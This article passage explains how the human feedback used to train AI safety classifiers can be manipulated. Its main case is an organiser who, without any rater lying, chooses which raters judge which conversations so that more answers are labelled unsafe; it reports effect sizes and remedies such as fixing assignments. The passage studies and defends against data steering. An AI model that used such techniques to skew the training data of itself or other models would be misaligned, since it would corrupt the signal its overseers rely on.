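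The researchers assume raters are honest. A bloc with a sixth of the votes could expect to influence about a sixth of the weight. It would no longer need to overturn a majority to have an effect, but it also couldn't take over every answer by creating a narrow majority. Halpern and his co-authors show how to drop reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, but this wouldn't reliably remove a bloc that lies about one company and is honest about everything else.

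### Choosing who judges what

All of these rules assume that the danger comes from the raters. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) asked what a dishonest organiser could do when all the raters are honest, just by choosing who judges which item.

In their example, Alice is more likely than Bob to call answers about health unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call answers about politics unsafe. Suppose Alice judges a political answer and Bob judges one about health. If the organiser swaps their tasks, both answers become more likely to get an "unsafe" label, even though Alice and Bob each still judge one answer and both tell the truth.

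The researchers tested this on DICES, a dataset in which 104 people had judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They gave a simulated organiser everyone's past judgments of 100 conversations. A program used these to predict how each person would judge 104 new ones, then assigned people to conversations to get as many "unsafe" verdicts as possible. Every person judged three conversations, every conversation had three judges, and the mix of men and women stayed the same. The researchers then looked up the actual judgments for these assignments, trained a small language model on them and counted how many unseen conversations it flagged as unsafe.

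The researchers compared against models trained on six assignments that ignored people's past judgments. They repeated the test on a second split of the same conversations and on a larger DICES dataset.

| Test | Change in share flagged as unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First split | +63.1 points | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Second split | +5.0 points | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset, three judgments per person | +8.9 points | 5.0 to 13.1 |
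| Larger dataset, nine judgments per person | +6.1 points | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first two rows involve the same people and the same method, so the large difference between them comes from how the conversations were split. A different language model showed a similar contrast, with increases of 37 and 2.4 points. The cut-off for flagging may explain part of this contrast. In an earlier comparison on the second split, the ordinary models flagged nothing, so their scores may have been too far below the cut-off for a moderate increase to reach it. The 63-point result is best treated as what can happen under favourable conditions, while the other tests suggest a smaller effect.

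An organiser who chooses which raters judge which items can steer the results about as efficiently as a cheat who falsifies labels. In a separate calculation, the researchers worked out how many assignments an organiser who knew every judgment in advance would have to change to produce chosen sets of majority verdicts. Of 120 such problems, 29 had no solution. In the 87 that could be solved and required any change, the organiser had to make between one and two new assignments for every label that a cheat would have had to flip.

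Neither a payment rule nor a strategyproof count would prevent this, because no rater is lying. The remedy is to limit the organiser's choices. The researchers tested one such limit on a dataset of 48 people's ratings of how hazardous road scenes looked in short videos. They trained one model on assignments chosen to raise the ratings and another on assignments chosen to lower them. The two models' average scores differed by 7.0 points out of 100. When half of the assignments were fixed in advance by a public rule that did not depend on past judgments, the difference fell to 2.8 points. With another type of image model, it fell from 9.0 to 3.5 points.

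Fixing half the assignments reduced the organiser's influence by about 60% without collecting any more ratings. This method resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, though the organiser still controlled the other half. The researchers tested it only on the videos, so we don't know how well it would work on the chatbot data, where steering had its largest effect.

A second remedy, grouping similar items and fixing how many each person judged from each group, gave less consistent results. On the videos, it reduced the difference between the two models to 5.0 points, from 6.5 with arbitrary groups. On the chatbot conversations, it had no clear benefit and, based on one secondary measure, may have made steering easier.

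Hiding raters' histories from the organiser should also help. On the videos, the models differed by 2.3 points when the organiser could link 16 past ratings to each person, 4.9 points with 64 and 7.0 with 288. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled which video each past rating belonged to.

This conflicts with the methods for catching dishonest raters, which need a record of who supplied each label. A developer could let only its auditors see those records and have a separate team assign the work.
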